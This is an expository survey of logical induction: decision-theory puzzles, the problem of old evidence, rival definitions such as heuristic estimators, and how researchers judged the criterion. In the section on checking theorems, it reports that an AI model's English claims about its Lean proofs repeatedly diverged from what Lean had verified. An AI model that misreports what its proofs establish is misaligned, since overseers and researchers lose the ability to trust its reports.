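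Whether a definition of rational belief should cover such cases depends on what the question means. In 1993, asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false meant asking about an unsettled claim, and a good reasoner needed sensible beliefs about it. A mathematician who gives the same answer after the proof may mean that a fairly short argument leads from the theorem's failure to a non-modular curve. That is an ordinary mathematical claim about proofs, and a logical inductor can assign it a probability like any other. On the orthodox view in philosophy, a conditional with an impossible premise is trivially true, so there is nothing further to get right, but this view does not help an agent that has to compare its options.

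### The agent that keeps taking $5

An agent that chooses by calculation has to consider what would happen if it took each available action. If the agent is a deterministic program, its output is a mathematical fact, so all but one of these suppositions are logically impossible, like 1=2.

The simplest example is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and nothing else is at stake. Each day the agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes the $5 and how much if it takes the $10, and it picks the option with the higher estimate. Taking the $10 earns more, but with at least one logical inductor the agent settles on the $5.

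To build this inductor, we start with a program like LIA and give one trader most of the money. The trader places conditional bets large enough to determine both of the agent's expectations.

| | Taking $5 | Taking $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff the trader bets on | about $5 | about $0 |
| Payoff if the agent does it | $5 | $10 |
| Agent's choice | takes it | never takes it |
| Result of the trader's bets | correct | called off |

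The trader loses nothing, so it can place the same bets again once the deductive process has confirmed the day's choice and payoff. No other trader has enough money to move the expectations much. The agent never learns that it is wrong about the $10, because it would have to take the $10 to find out.

The agent can assign a high conditional probability to getting nothing if it takes the $10, even though PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and the price of that sentence approaches a dollar. Suppose "the agent takes the $10" costs 0.01 cents and "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" costs 0.0099 cents. The conditional probability of getting nothing is then 99%, although the theorem is underpriced by less than a hundredth of a cent.

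One repair is to require prices that obey truth tables exactly and to price every proved sentence at exactly $1. "The agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" would then have a price of $0, and the agent would choose correctly as long as taking the $10 had positive probability. But this works only when the agent can prove what its actions lead to. Usually it would have to learn that from experience, which it doesn't have for actions it never takes.

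### Trying things out

Another repair is to make the agent explore, by having it take either the $10 or the $5 whenever the market's price for the sentence saying it will do so falls below some small threshold. Like other sentences that refer to their own prices, these sentences keep the market uncertain, so the agent occasionally tries each option. Mistaken bets about the $10 then lose money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. A later theory, bounded inductive rationality, makes testing options a requirement in its definition of a rational agent.

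Exploration can be dangerous when an option is disastrous. It can also mislead the agent, because an action taken as an experiment may have different effects from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of $100 multiplied by the market's price for "the agent takes the $5". An agent that reliably took the $5 would earn about $105. But the market price does not reflect whether the agent is about to explore, so on exploration days the bonus is the same whichever option the agent tries, and the $10 always looks $5 better. The agent learns to take the $10, the price falls to near zero, and the agent ends up with about $10.

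*An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses letting an early stage of the inductor decide when to explore, so that later stages can predict it. On a day without exploration, the later stages can then be certain that there will be none, and the agent is again evaluating an action it is certain not to take. In the comments, one reader called exploration a hack and thought a good theory should rely on the natural uncertainty of an agent that has not finished thinking. Another pointed out that standard algorithms for choosing among slot machines all explore. The first replied that a gambler with many rounds to play learns something useful for later rounds, whereas a one-off decision here includes exploration only to make the suppositions well defined. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a series of agents, each of which learns how to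 achieve its goals by computing what earlier agents did and what traders had predicted.

How an agent should explore is a question about action, but the 5-and-10 agent also has a bad belief. It expects to get nothing if it takes the $10, although a short proof shows that it would get $10. Ordinary probability theory has a related gap, since it leaves conditional probabilities undefined when the condition has probability zero. But a coherent reasoner who was certain of the proof would avoid the mistake if taking the $10 had any positive probability. The criterion therefore has a real gap as a definition of rational belief. The gap arises because the criterion judges conditional beliefs by bets that are called off if the condition is false.

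### Deciding as if the answer were unknown

An agent with perfectly good beliefs can still have trouble deciding when to use them. Demski and colleagues describe a case called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that can predict people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid if it had landed heads.

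Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads, paying only loses $10. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, recommends paying anyway, because it chooses the response with the highest expected payoff under the agent's original probabilities. An agent that decides by its latest beliefs would want to modify itself before the toss so that it would pay after heads. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that picks its whole policy by its original probabilities never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that payoffs depend only on how it effectively behaves.

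If the coin is replaced with the parity of a remote digit of pi, an agent that has computed the digit would have to choose as if it had not. A Bayesian who has seen a coin land can go back to the prior it held before the toss, but a logical inductor has no such prior, and its early prices may be absurd.

Universal inductors, which start without any proofs, looked like a possible substitute for a prior. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why they do not work. They spread probability over different theories, but the probabilities of a powerful universal inductor already reflect the digits of pi. This is because a string that follows pi for a long time and then departs from it is much more complex than pi itself, so it gets very little probability. An agent using such an inductor as its prior would therefore already know the digits when making its decision.

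*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tries a more direct method, which it calls "just a dirty trick". The agent runs an inductor for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy. The policy can then use the prices of an inductor that has run for longer. If the digit is too hard to compute in the early stage, the agent eventually learns to pay Omega. It also takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem, since the method includes exploration. Stopping earlier makes the agent pay in more cases but also makes it rely on cruder beliefs, and the post gives no principle for deciding when to stop.

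The method probably fails in a case called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an exploration, so crossing deliberately would be safe. If the agent had a proof that crossing ends badly, it would cross only when exploring, and crossing would indeed end badly. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove "if there is a proof that crossing ends badly, then crossing ends badly". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing ends badly, so it chooses not to cross. Stopping earlier helps only for a while, because the early stage also finds the argument eventually.

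### Beliefs that can answer new questions

Another difficulty with relying on earlier beliefs is that the earlier self cannot have considered every situation the later self will meet. Its beliefs need to be implicit, meaning that it can work out an answer when asked. A logical inductor instead has to calculate all of a day's prices together, because traders may use the price of any sentence when betting on any other.

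A later proposal separates sentences by length. A trader betting on a sentence may look only at prices of sentences that are no longer than it, on the same day or earlier. Finding one price then means solving a finite series of finite problems, even though the market covers infinitely many sentences. Each trader carries its money from shorter sentences to longer ones, and on sentences of a given length it can never spend more than it brought there or had left there the day before.

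The thinking time for each question would grow only in proportion to the question's length. The early self could not compute the trillionth digit of pi in the time allowed, so it would remain uncertain and pay Omega. If the question were whether 206,892,346 is even, it would see the answer at once and keep its money.

But the restriction weakens the market. Traders cannot use the price of a longer sentence to correct the price of a shorter one, so some of the arguments that present expectations agree with future ones no longer work. Money can also keep moving to longer sentences without ever coming back, and no program can always tell whether a trader's plan has this flaw. Beliefs about extremely long sentences may therefore be worthless. The author had not solved these problems and encouraged others to try.

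The puzzle about pi can be restated so that nobody has to imagine false arithmetic. Some people doubt that the original makes sense, because the digit is connected to so much other mathematics that Omega could not imagine a different digit and leave everything else unchanged. Omega's conclusion about the agent might also depend on which of the agent's calculations it happened to alter. In the restated version, Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd, and it does this before anyone can compute the digit. Later, everyone computes it. If it is even, the agent receives $10 with the probability that Omega estimated, and if it is odd, the agent can pay or refuse. At even odds, an agent that Omega expects to pay is $4.50 better off on average.

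In all these cases, an agent that has computed the digit is right to be certain of it. The dispute is about whether the agent should act on that certainty, so updatelessness belongs to a theory of action. Requiring a reasoner to unlearn a proof would make the criterion a worse definition of rational belief.

### Mercury and general relativity

Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The discrepancy is about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the new theory.

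Bayes' theorem does not easily explain why the observed motion of Mercury supports general relativity. Let H be general relativity and E the observed motion. By 1915 astronomers were practically certain of E, so Pr(E) was about 1. Then Pr(H given E) = Pr(H and E)/Pr(E) is about the same as Pr(H), so E gives H almost no support. Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980.

Garber replied that physicists had learned something new in 1915, namely that H implies E. A logically omniscient reasoner could not learn this, but a limited one can. Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 10% before anyone has done the calculation. If the theory is true and says anything definite about Mercury, it has to give the observed figure, so the physicist might think there is a 60% chance that it will. If it is false, it could give almost any figure, and the chance might be 10%. When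 the calculation comes out right, the theory's probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%.

Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, have extended this approach to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that their versions are either unsound or under-motivated.

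A logical inductor can accommodate Garber's answer. It can be uncertain both about a physical theory and about what the theory implies, and its price for the theory can rise when the deductive process outputs the result of the calculation. The criterion does not determine how far the price should rise on that day, or even whether it should rise.

Garber's answer also assumes that the physicist already had the theory in mind. An ideal Bayesian starts with every hypothesis and updates all of them as evidence arrives, so it never has to assess a new hypothesis against old evidence. Human scientists, however, had no good theory of Mercury's motion until Einstein invented one. Garrabrant and colleagues think a strong solution would explain how to generate new theories. Logical inductors find theirs "by sheer brute force", trying every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. They do get better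 at recognising patterns in data they have already seen, which Garrabrant and colleagues say solves the problem in a weak sense.

LIA gives a new trader no credit for how well its method fits old evidence. Trader number 1,000 joins on day 1,000, and its trades get the same tiny weight whether its method would have predicted the previous 999 days perfectly or badly. It can gain influence only through new bets. Old data help only through traders that analyze them, such as one that finds the formula that best fits everything released so far and bets that the formula will continue to hold.

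Physicists before 1915 were not irrational for failing to think of general relativity, so a definition of rational belief does not need a method for inventing theories. It should cover how much known facts should raise confidence in a theory once someone has proposed it. On this point, the criterion requires only that the market eventually stop losing money to traders that use the better theory.

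## Other proposed definitions of good reasoning under logical uncertainty

Alternatives to the logical induction criterion differ mainly in what they evaluate. The oldest set standards for the beliefs a reasoner would end up with. Others set standards for forecasts or choices over a long series of questions. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wants a standard for the estimate that a given set of arguments supports.

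### Probabilities for every sentence

Hacking's weakened coherence (1967) is the least strict of these definitions. It allows probabilities to violate any logical relation that the reasoner has not noticed, and it does not favour any particular probability for a claim that nobody has proved or disproved.

Haim Gaifman's approach, begun in 1964, requires far more. In the version he and Marc Snir published in 1982, the language contains arithmetic plus "empirical" predicates, such as "the nth swan is white", and every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 from the start. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so Gaifman and Snir settled for definable values on simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic at all. The framework also does not allow uncertainty about a digit of pi, because it is about scientific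 evidence.

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) builds a theory by drawing sentences at random, with short ones more likely, and keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the finished theory contains it. Every consistent sentence has a positive probability, because it might be drawn first, and a program can approximate all the probabilities in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues adopted this framework and know of no earlier formal statement of uniform non-dogmatism. Hutter and colleagues proved that some coherent, non-dogmatic priors are also Gaifman inductive, though no program can approximate one.

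Coherence is hard to work with even without that extra demand. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can approach every probability from below for any coherent set of probabilities over PA, which would let it report, for example, that a sentence was "at least 40% likely". Such a program could go through the sentences in order, each time choosing "true" or "false" so that the choices so far kept a positive probability. It would end up with a consistent theory that extends PA and decides every sentence, which no program can produce. They remain unsure how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. One of their suggestions is to require only that someone who has learned A, and that A implies B, be certain of B. Their June 2026 paper does not cite logical induction, which does learn logically and has computable daily prices, though those prices are incoherent on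 any particular day.

PA proves the output of every computation that halts, so a coherent reasoner over PA is certain of all of them. Only the approximations to such a reasoner can be uncertain about a calculation, and the definitions of Gaifman, Demski and Hutter place almost no conditions on the approximations. Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares made this argument in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) and proposed some conditions. Roughly, if an efficient program lists groups of sentences and exactly one sentence in each group is true, the probabilities in the nth group should add up to nearly 1 by day n, for large n. The logical induction criterion implies this, since a trader could otherwise keep buying or selling whole groups at a profit. Inductive coherence does not require a reasoner to assign 10% probability to each possible value of an unknown digit, and members of the same research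 group treated such statistical patterns in separate papers.

### The forerunner of the market method

In defensive forecasting, the method of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer described earlier, forecasts are good if a chosen betting strategy cannot make money from them. What counts as good therefore depends on the strategy. For example, some strategies get rich against any badly calibrated forecaster, so forecasts that keep one of these strategies from making money must be well calibrated.

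Logical induction also starts with the bettors and derives the prices from them. Unlike defensive forecasting, it had to handle many related sentences at once, some of which are proved only after a very long time or never. Garrabrant and colleagues credit a different precedent, a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock on learning algorithms that bet on events.

### Average error, partial models and choices

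In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel judge programs by their average error on a type of question, given a probability distribution over questions of each size k. For example, the question might be whether a random k-digit number is prime. A polynomial-time program is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error as k grows. Equivalently, no polynomial-time program can predict its errors. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions, for instance when the program may use some extra information fixed in advance for each size, and that their estimates approximately obey many laws of probability. The definition does not apply to a claim outside such a family of questions, such as the twin prime conjecture.

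Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) is again based on betting. In a stream of data whose nth bit records whether n is prime, the model "no even number above 2 is prime" predicts half the bits and leaves the others open. A Bayesian has to combine this model with guesses about the odd numbers, and can go wrong if every combination is false. Kosoy's forecaster starts from a list of such partial models and comes to agree with each one that is true. Similarly, a trader in a logical market can restrict its bets to the sentences it has a method for. However, Kosoy's theorem covers only observations that eventually arrive, so it does not apply to independent sentences.

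*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a similar test to choices. Each day an agent picks an option and states how much it expects to earn. A hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, it does not overestimate what it earns.
- If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it, and may ignore it only if it falls short of its promises in those tests.

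An auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and the winner pays its bid and keeps the reward, produces such an agent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents learn to value lotteries at their average payoff, including lotteries on digits that merely look random. They also characterise the outcomes these agents can reach in games with each other. Because the agent has to test hypotheses, it avoids the 5-and-10 problem.

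Only rewards that the agent actually receives count in this theory. That removes the most questionable part of the logical induction criterion, the unlimited gains that exist only in plausible worlds. It also removes any constraint on beliefs that never affect a reward, so the agent could hold any opinion about the consistency of PA.

### Estimates from presumed independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to make precise a practice that number theorists have long used to estimate quantities they cannot calculate. If someone has estimates for the probabilities of A and B, and knows of no connection between them, the default estimate for the probability of "A and B" is the product of the two estimates.

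About 1 in ln N of the numbers up to N are prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N, which grows without limit. This estimate can be revised to account for connections between the two claims. For example, if x is an odd prime, x+2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x+1, a similar correction rules out every pair except 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even.

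Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns the best guess in light of those arguments. Like a proof checker, it would not have to find the arguments. They list six properties it should have:

- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs.
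- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It does not depend on the order or repetition of arguments.
- It presumes independence when no argument suggests a connection.

They know of no estimator with all six properties, and their best attempt sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. The logical induction criterion has a clear advantage here because there is a proof that it can be satisfied.

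Fermat's last theorem shows both the appeal and the danger of the method. For fourth powers, the method first estimates a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%. Noticing that every solution has larger multiples lowers it to 1.4%, and two facts about how fourth powers are spread out raise it to 2.2%. For cubes, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, although none does. It turns out to fail because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, through a formula that turns each solution into a larger one.

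Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no digits known, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first of these digits is 5 raises it to 90.5, and after all twenty proofs it equals the true sum, 78. Before seeing any proof, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90. Logical inductors similarly expect no drift in their future prices.

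However, an estimator could pass this test by treating questions about its own output as a special case. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a test much like Kosoy and Appel's, in which errors must average out over a known distribution of problems. For one apparently simple family of problems, products of correlated normal variables, computing even a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard, so presumably no efficient program can do it.

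More recent work has a narrower target. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an estimator given a suitable explanation of a program's structure should be able to match the accuracy of random sampling in the same running time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume untried inputs behave like the ones it has tried.

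Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for a simple kind of neural network with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). For networks with n units in each layer, their method reaches a given accuracy in about 1/n of the time sampling needs. In experiments with a width of 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and a fairly small target error. Trained networks are much harder, because an estimator needs information about the structure that training creates. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director estimates a roughly 10% chance that the Center will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

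### Is this number prime?

Suppose N is a hundred-digit number and someone has checked that no prime below 100 divides it. About one in 230 numbers of this size is prime. About 12% of numbers have no prime factor below 100, and every prime of this size is among them. Ruling out the small factors therefore raises the probability that N is prime by a factor of about 8.3, to 3.6%.

Presuming independence takes some care even here. Multiplying together the chances that N is not divisible by each smaller prime does not give the figure of 1 in 230. The product is about 1 in 410 for all the primes below N, and about 1 in 205 for the primes up to the square root of N, which are enough to test whether N is prime. Divisibility by different large primes is not quite independent, and an estimator would need a further argument to correct for this. Christiano and colleagues get the right formula by a less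 direct calculation, in which the density of primes at each size depends on the density at smaller sizes.

Three definitions apply to this question and some related ones as follows. X stands for 10^(10^n), which has too many digits for any polynomial-time program to write out.

| Claim | Coherent beliefs over PA | Logical inductor on day n | Presumption of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hundred-digit number N is prime | 0 or 100% | Any price on a given day | About 3.6% |
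| The nth number on an efficiently generated list, written out in full, is prime | 0 or 100% | Close to the truth for large n | An estimate from its size and known factors |
| There is a prime between X and X + ln X | 0 or 100% | Close to 63% for large n | About 63% |
| The first number above X with no prime factor below 100 is prime | 0 or 100% | Close to 0 for large n | About 3.6 in 10^n |

Coherent beliefs are always right in the table, which is why they are no help to a person with limited time.

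A logical inductor's answer in the second row follows from the existence of a polynomial-time test for primality, which Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found in 2002. A trader can run the test on each number on the list, so a market that kept charging 3.6 cents would lose money without limit. An optimal polynomial-time estimator would also have to give the right answers, and a rational agent in the sense of Oesterheld and colleagues would learn to use the test when choosing bets. None of these definitions depends on whether anyone has discovered the test, so the logical induction criterion already required a reasoner in 1990 to learn the answers eventually.

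A heuristic estimator keeps its estimate of 3.6% until someone supplies the result of the test as an argument. This difference does not count against the logical induction criterion, because a good reasoner should eventually do an easy calculation, whereas a heuristic estimator is meant to report what the arguments so far support.

In the third row, each of the roughly ln X numbers in the interval has a chance of about 1 in ln X of being prime. The chance that none of them is prime is about 1/e, or 37%, so the chance that at least one is prime is about 63%. An estimator can assign this probability before seeing any interval. A logical inductor will assign it in the long run, provided that no efficient method can detect which intervals contain primes.

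### Experience and argument

The first row shows a weakness of the criterion. The argument for 3.6% is already good on the first day, but the criterion does not require a reasoner to accept it by any particular day. Christiano and colleagues make the same complaint using the twin prime conjecture. Systems like logical induction would not automatically raise the conjecture's probability when presented with the argument from independence, although they would eventually learn to trust such arguments after these had led to good predictions.

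Extrapolating from observed cases can also be less accurate than reasoning from a general argument. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* considers the numbers up to 2^30, scoring +1 for each number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for each other number. Suppose that 1,000 random numbers have a total score of 40. Extrapolating from this sample gives an average of 0.04 for all the numbers. Presuming instead that the scores are balanced and unconnected gives an expected total of only the 40 points already found, and dividing by 2^30 gives an average of almost exactly zero. The second estimate is much better. According to the post, the lack of connection between the scores is unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis has since appeared, in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the total score up to x grows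 hardly faster than the square root of x, as it would for coin tosses.

A mechanistic estimator's refusal to extrapolate can look absurd. *Competing with sampling* describes a program with n-bit inputs that has returned 1 on all hundred inputs tried, while the only available argument suggests an average of 0. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2^n. The Alignment Research Center expects that if the program always returns 1, a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation. Until then, its estimate may be a fair summary of the argument, but it is a poor belief, because anyone betting on the next output would do much better to extrapolate from the outputs seen so far, as a logical inductor learns to do.

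A logical inductor can in principle use both track records and arguments from independence, because some traders follow the former and others can carry out the latter. The criterion makes the market give more weight to traders that have done well over time, but it provides no way to give weight to a good argument before that argument has a track record.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that remains however long the market runs. The estimated chance falls tenfold each day, so probably only a few numbers on the list are prime, and the criterion requires the price to approach zero. Suppose a market always charges a thousand times the estimate. Until a proof arrives, a trader who sells at that price could lose almost a dollar on each share, so with limited risk it can have only a limited number of shares outstanding. The overcharges shrink so fast that its total profit is limited too.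 The criterion therefore cannot distinguish one chance in a billion from one in a million on such a list. Cryptographers depend on such distinctions, and Christiano and colleagues hope to estimate probabilities as small as 2^−256, which no feasible amount of sampling could distinguish from zero.

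## How researchers have judged the criterion

Researchers have called logical induction a large step forward, a plausible sketch, and part of a programme that will probably never help anyone build an AI system. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the theorems could be correct even if the criterion is the wrong definition of good reasoning, and the right definition could still be useless in practice.

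### "A portion" of good reasoning

In the conference version of their paper, Garrabrant and colleagues say only that they believe the definition "captures a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. They base this on the analogy with older Dutch book arguments and the variety of properties that follow from the definition. They concede that their algorithm, LIA, is inefficient and that its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also find the way LIA updates its beliefs "not very transparent", and allow that there may be a more principled account of how a single new proof should change a probability.

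"Logical Induction" argues only indirectly that the criterion is useful. It expects practical systems to rely on heuristics and approximations, and suggests that scientists could more easily make such systems reliable by relating them to an idealised algorithm known to behave well. It calls logical induction a first step towards such ideals.

In late 2016, MIRI held a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. It called the framework a large step forward because it gives a model of good reasoning about logical facts with limited computing resources, and because that model was already producing preliminary insights into decision theory. MIRI also described the self-trust theorem as an advance, since its earlier work had aimed at a computable reasoner that could trust its own conclusions.

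### Checking the theorems

The best-known critics, IAFF User 240 and Diffractor, took the main theorems for granted and objected to the definition of exploitation, which IAFF User 240 thought too weak and Diffractor thought too strong. Several people have built further proofs on the theorems, which is some evidence that the original results are sound. The conference version adds little to that evidence, because it leaves out the proofs and refers readers to the 2016 paper.

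A stronger check would be to write the proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step. No machine-checked version of the 2016 theorems appears to be public. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean to formalise part of a neighbouring subject, the theory of games between programs that can read each other's source code. A typical player is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". PA proves that if φ is provable in PA, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves φ, and both FairBots cooperate.

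Lean has also been used to check proofs about logical inductors themselves. The 2026 LessWrong post *what comes with cheap math* describes two months of research on when one logical inductor should trust another. An AI model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, worked out proofs and checked them in Lean. The researcher had not yet read the Lean proofs, or even the theorem statements in Lean. Instead, they questioned the AI about them and tried to understand the arguments as they would in an ordinary paper. Several times, this revealed big gaps between what the AI claimed in English and what Lean had verified. Such gaps can arise because Lean checks whether the steps of a proof are valid, not whether someone has made the theorem easy by adding an assumption.

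The post also warns that Lean "can't distinguish a good model from a bad one". For instance, if someone added to the criterion the pointless requirement that "1+1=2" cost 3 cents on the first day, Lean would still accept proofs that some computable market meets the new definition and that all the same properties follow. To reject the definition, someone has to judge that the extra requirement has nothing to do with good reasoning.

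According to the post, this kind of judgement is now the bottleneck. An elaborate mathematical model is weaker evidence that someone has thought hard about a problem now that an AI can produce one on request.

### What mathematicians made of the definition

Yuan was excited by the paper, hoped that mathematicians would pay it more attention, and speculated that it might explain the role of informal probabilistic arguments in mathematics. One such argument, by Kent Boklan and John Conway, supports the conjecture that 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537 are the only Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2^n) + 1). The criterion has done little to explain that role, since it does not require a reasoner to give such an argument any weight by a particular day.

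Corfield's objection, in the comments on Yuan's article, was that the paper has very little to say about what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. Following the mathematician George Pólya, Corfield thought that much of the answer was analogy, and mentioned the way Leonhard Euler added up the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. The function sin x/x is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. A polynomial with the same roots, and the value 1 at x = 0, would be the product

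(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Euler assumed that sin x/x factors in this way too, although it is not a polynomial. Its power series begins 1 − x²/6, so comparing the x² terms gives a sum of π²/6. This sum is correct, but more than a century passed before Karl Weierstrass proved the general theorem that justifies the factorisation.

Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor will learn any analogy that a polynomial-time method can detect. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another, and that φₙ and ψₙ are hard to settle but usually have the same truth value. The inductor's prices for φₙ and ψₙ will then approach each other, except where it learns to predict the exceptions. If human mathematicians have a repeatable method of making accurate creative leaps, a polynomial-time trader can presumably use it, so the inductor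 must eventually do at least as well.

Another mathematician, Mike Shulman, found this interesting "at least philosophically" but doubted that many real analogies could be written as two matching lists, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. Euler's inference concerned one function and one sum, and the criterion sets no requirements for a single inference. The reply therefore supports the criterion as a long-run standard but doesn't answer Corfield's question about what makes a particular belief reasonable.

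The mathematicians Terence Tao and John Baez joined the discussion but did not judge the criterion. Tao mentioned Boaz Barak's proposal for a Bayesian version of complexity theory, which did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which accounts for the resources that reasoning uses. Soares, one of the paper's five authors, hoped that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and said it already offered a model of a "finite-but-large reasoner".

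The discussion shows that able mathematicians took the idea seriously, but Yuan was not a wholly independent judge. Yuan had interned unpaid at MIRI in 2013, attended three of its early workshops and sometimes tutored its staff.

### Philosophers and long-run guarantees

The criterion has influenced philosophical work less than one might expect from its subject. Mercier and colleagues, for example, do not cite it, though their reasons for distrusting probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit apply to the criterion.

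They do not object to long-run guarantees as such, and think John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run, we are all dead" is too quick. Statisticians constantly use results about infinitely large samples to draw conclusions from finite ones. This works because the theory also gives some guarantee about how fast the estimates converge, and a sensible scientist relies on such a result only if the rate is reasonable. Probabilities that are merely computable in the limit come with no such rate. This is a fair criticism of a logical inductor's limiting beliefs. The theorems about daily prices are more informative, since they describe beliefs the reasoner actually holds, but they also lack rates of convergence.

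People who work on logical uncertainty rate the criterion much more highly. Some computer scientists who study betting markets for claims that may never be settled call it the crown jewel of that literature. But they object that, because it pays out on proofs, it is a market in what a theory can prove rather than in what is true.

### Second thoughts in agent foundations

Logical induction came out of agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research, centred on MIRI, that looks for mathematical descriptions of idealised agents. People in the field have revised their opinions of it, some upward and some downward.

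MIRI initially hoped to develop decision theory using agents built on logical inductors, some of which learned sensible beliefs about their own actions. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant later described two problems with such agents. The agents cannot observe the results of actions they do not take, as in the 5-and-10 problem, and they cannot choose as if they had not yet done a calculation. Garrabrant believed that neither problem was limited to logical induction. If so, the problems are a reason to doubt that a theory of belief would quickly lead to a theory of action, but no particular reason to doubt the criterion.

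Demski called logical induction "the gold standard" in 2018, and found Diffractor's proof that constant beliefs fail the criterion puzzling but far from damning. Demski's later *Market Logic I* is less enthusiastic, describing logical induction as "a somewhat plausible sketch" of reasoning with limited computation. The two descriptions are compatible, because the best available theory can still be a sketch. But the later post also urges caution because the laws of probability emerge from the market only if the framework assumes classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false. The limiting beliefs are therefore coherent partly because of how the definition values bets.

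Richard Ngo had criticised logical induction for assigning probabilities to propositions, when science mostly develops models that are only approximately true. In *towards a formal scientific epistemology* (2026), Ngo withdraws the criticism and calls logical induction "a major step" towards a formal account of how science works. Ngo now compares the traders to scientific theories, and a trader's wealth to something like a theory's degree of truth. A trader can bet on a few sentences and ignore the rest, just as the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium and is no worse a theory for that, whereas a standard Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every observation.

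Ngo also sees gaps in the comparison. Traders earn money only from new evidence, while scientists give a theory some credit for explaining what they already knew. Many traders also contain nothing like a theory. For example, one might buy "A or B" whenever it is cheaper than A alone, without estimating the probability of either.

A commenter raised the more basic difficulty that LIA works with any ordering of the traders, so the influence it gives each one is largely arbitrary, and it never stops computing a trader that has done badly. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer base their theory of bounded inductive rationality on an auction in which a hypothesis that runs out of money drops out, and the commenter thought Ngo's idea fitted that theory better. The objection seems right, and it limits what Ngo's praise shows about the definition. The criterion applies only to prices, so a market could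 satisfy it without keeping any record of traders' wealth.

### A funder's doubts

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's work came from Open Philanthropy, which funds research on risks from AI. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed a set of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that this line of research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other technical work.

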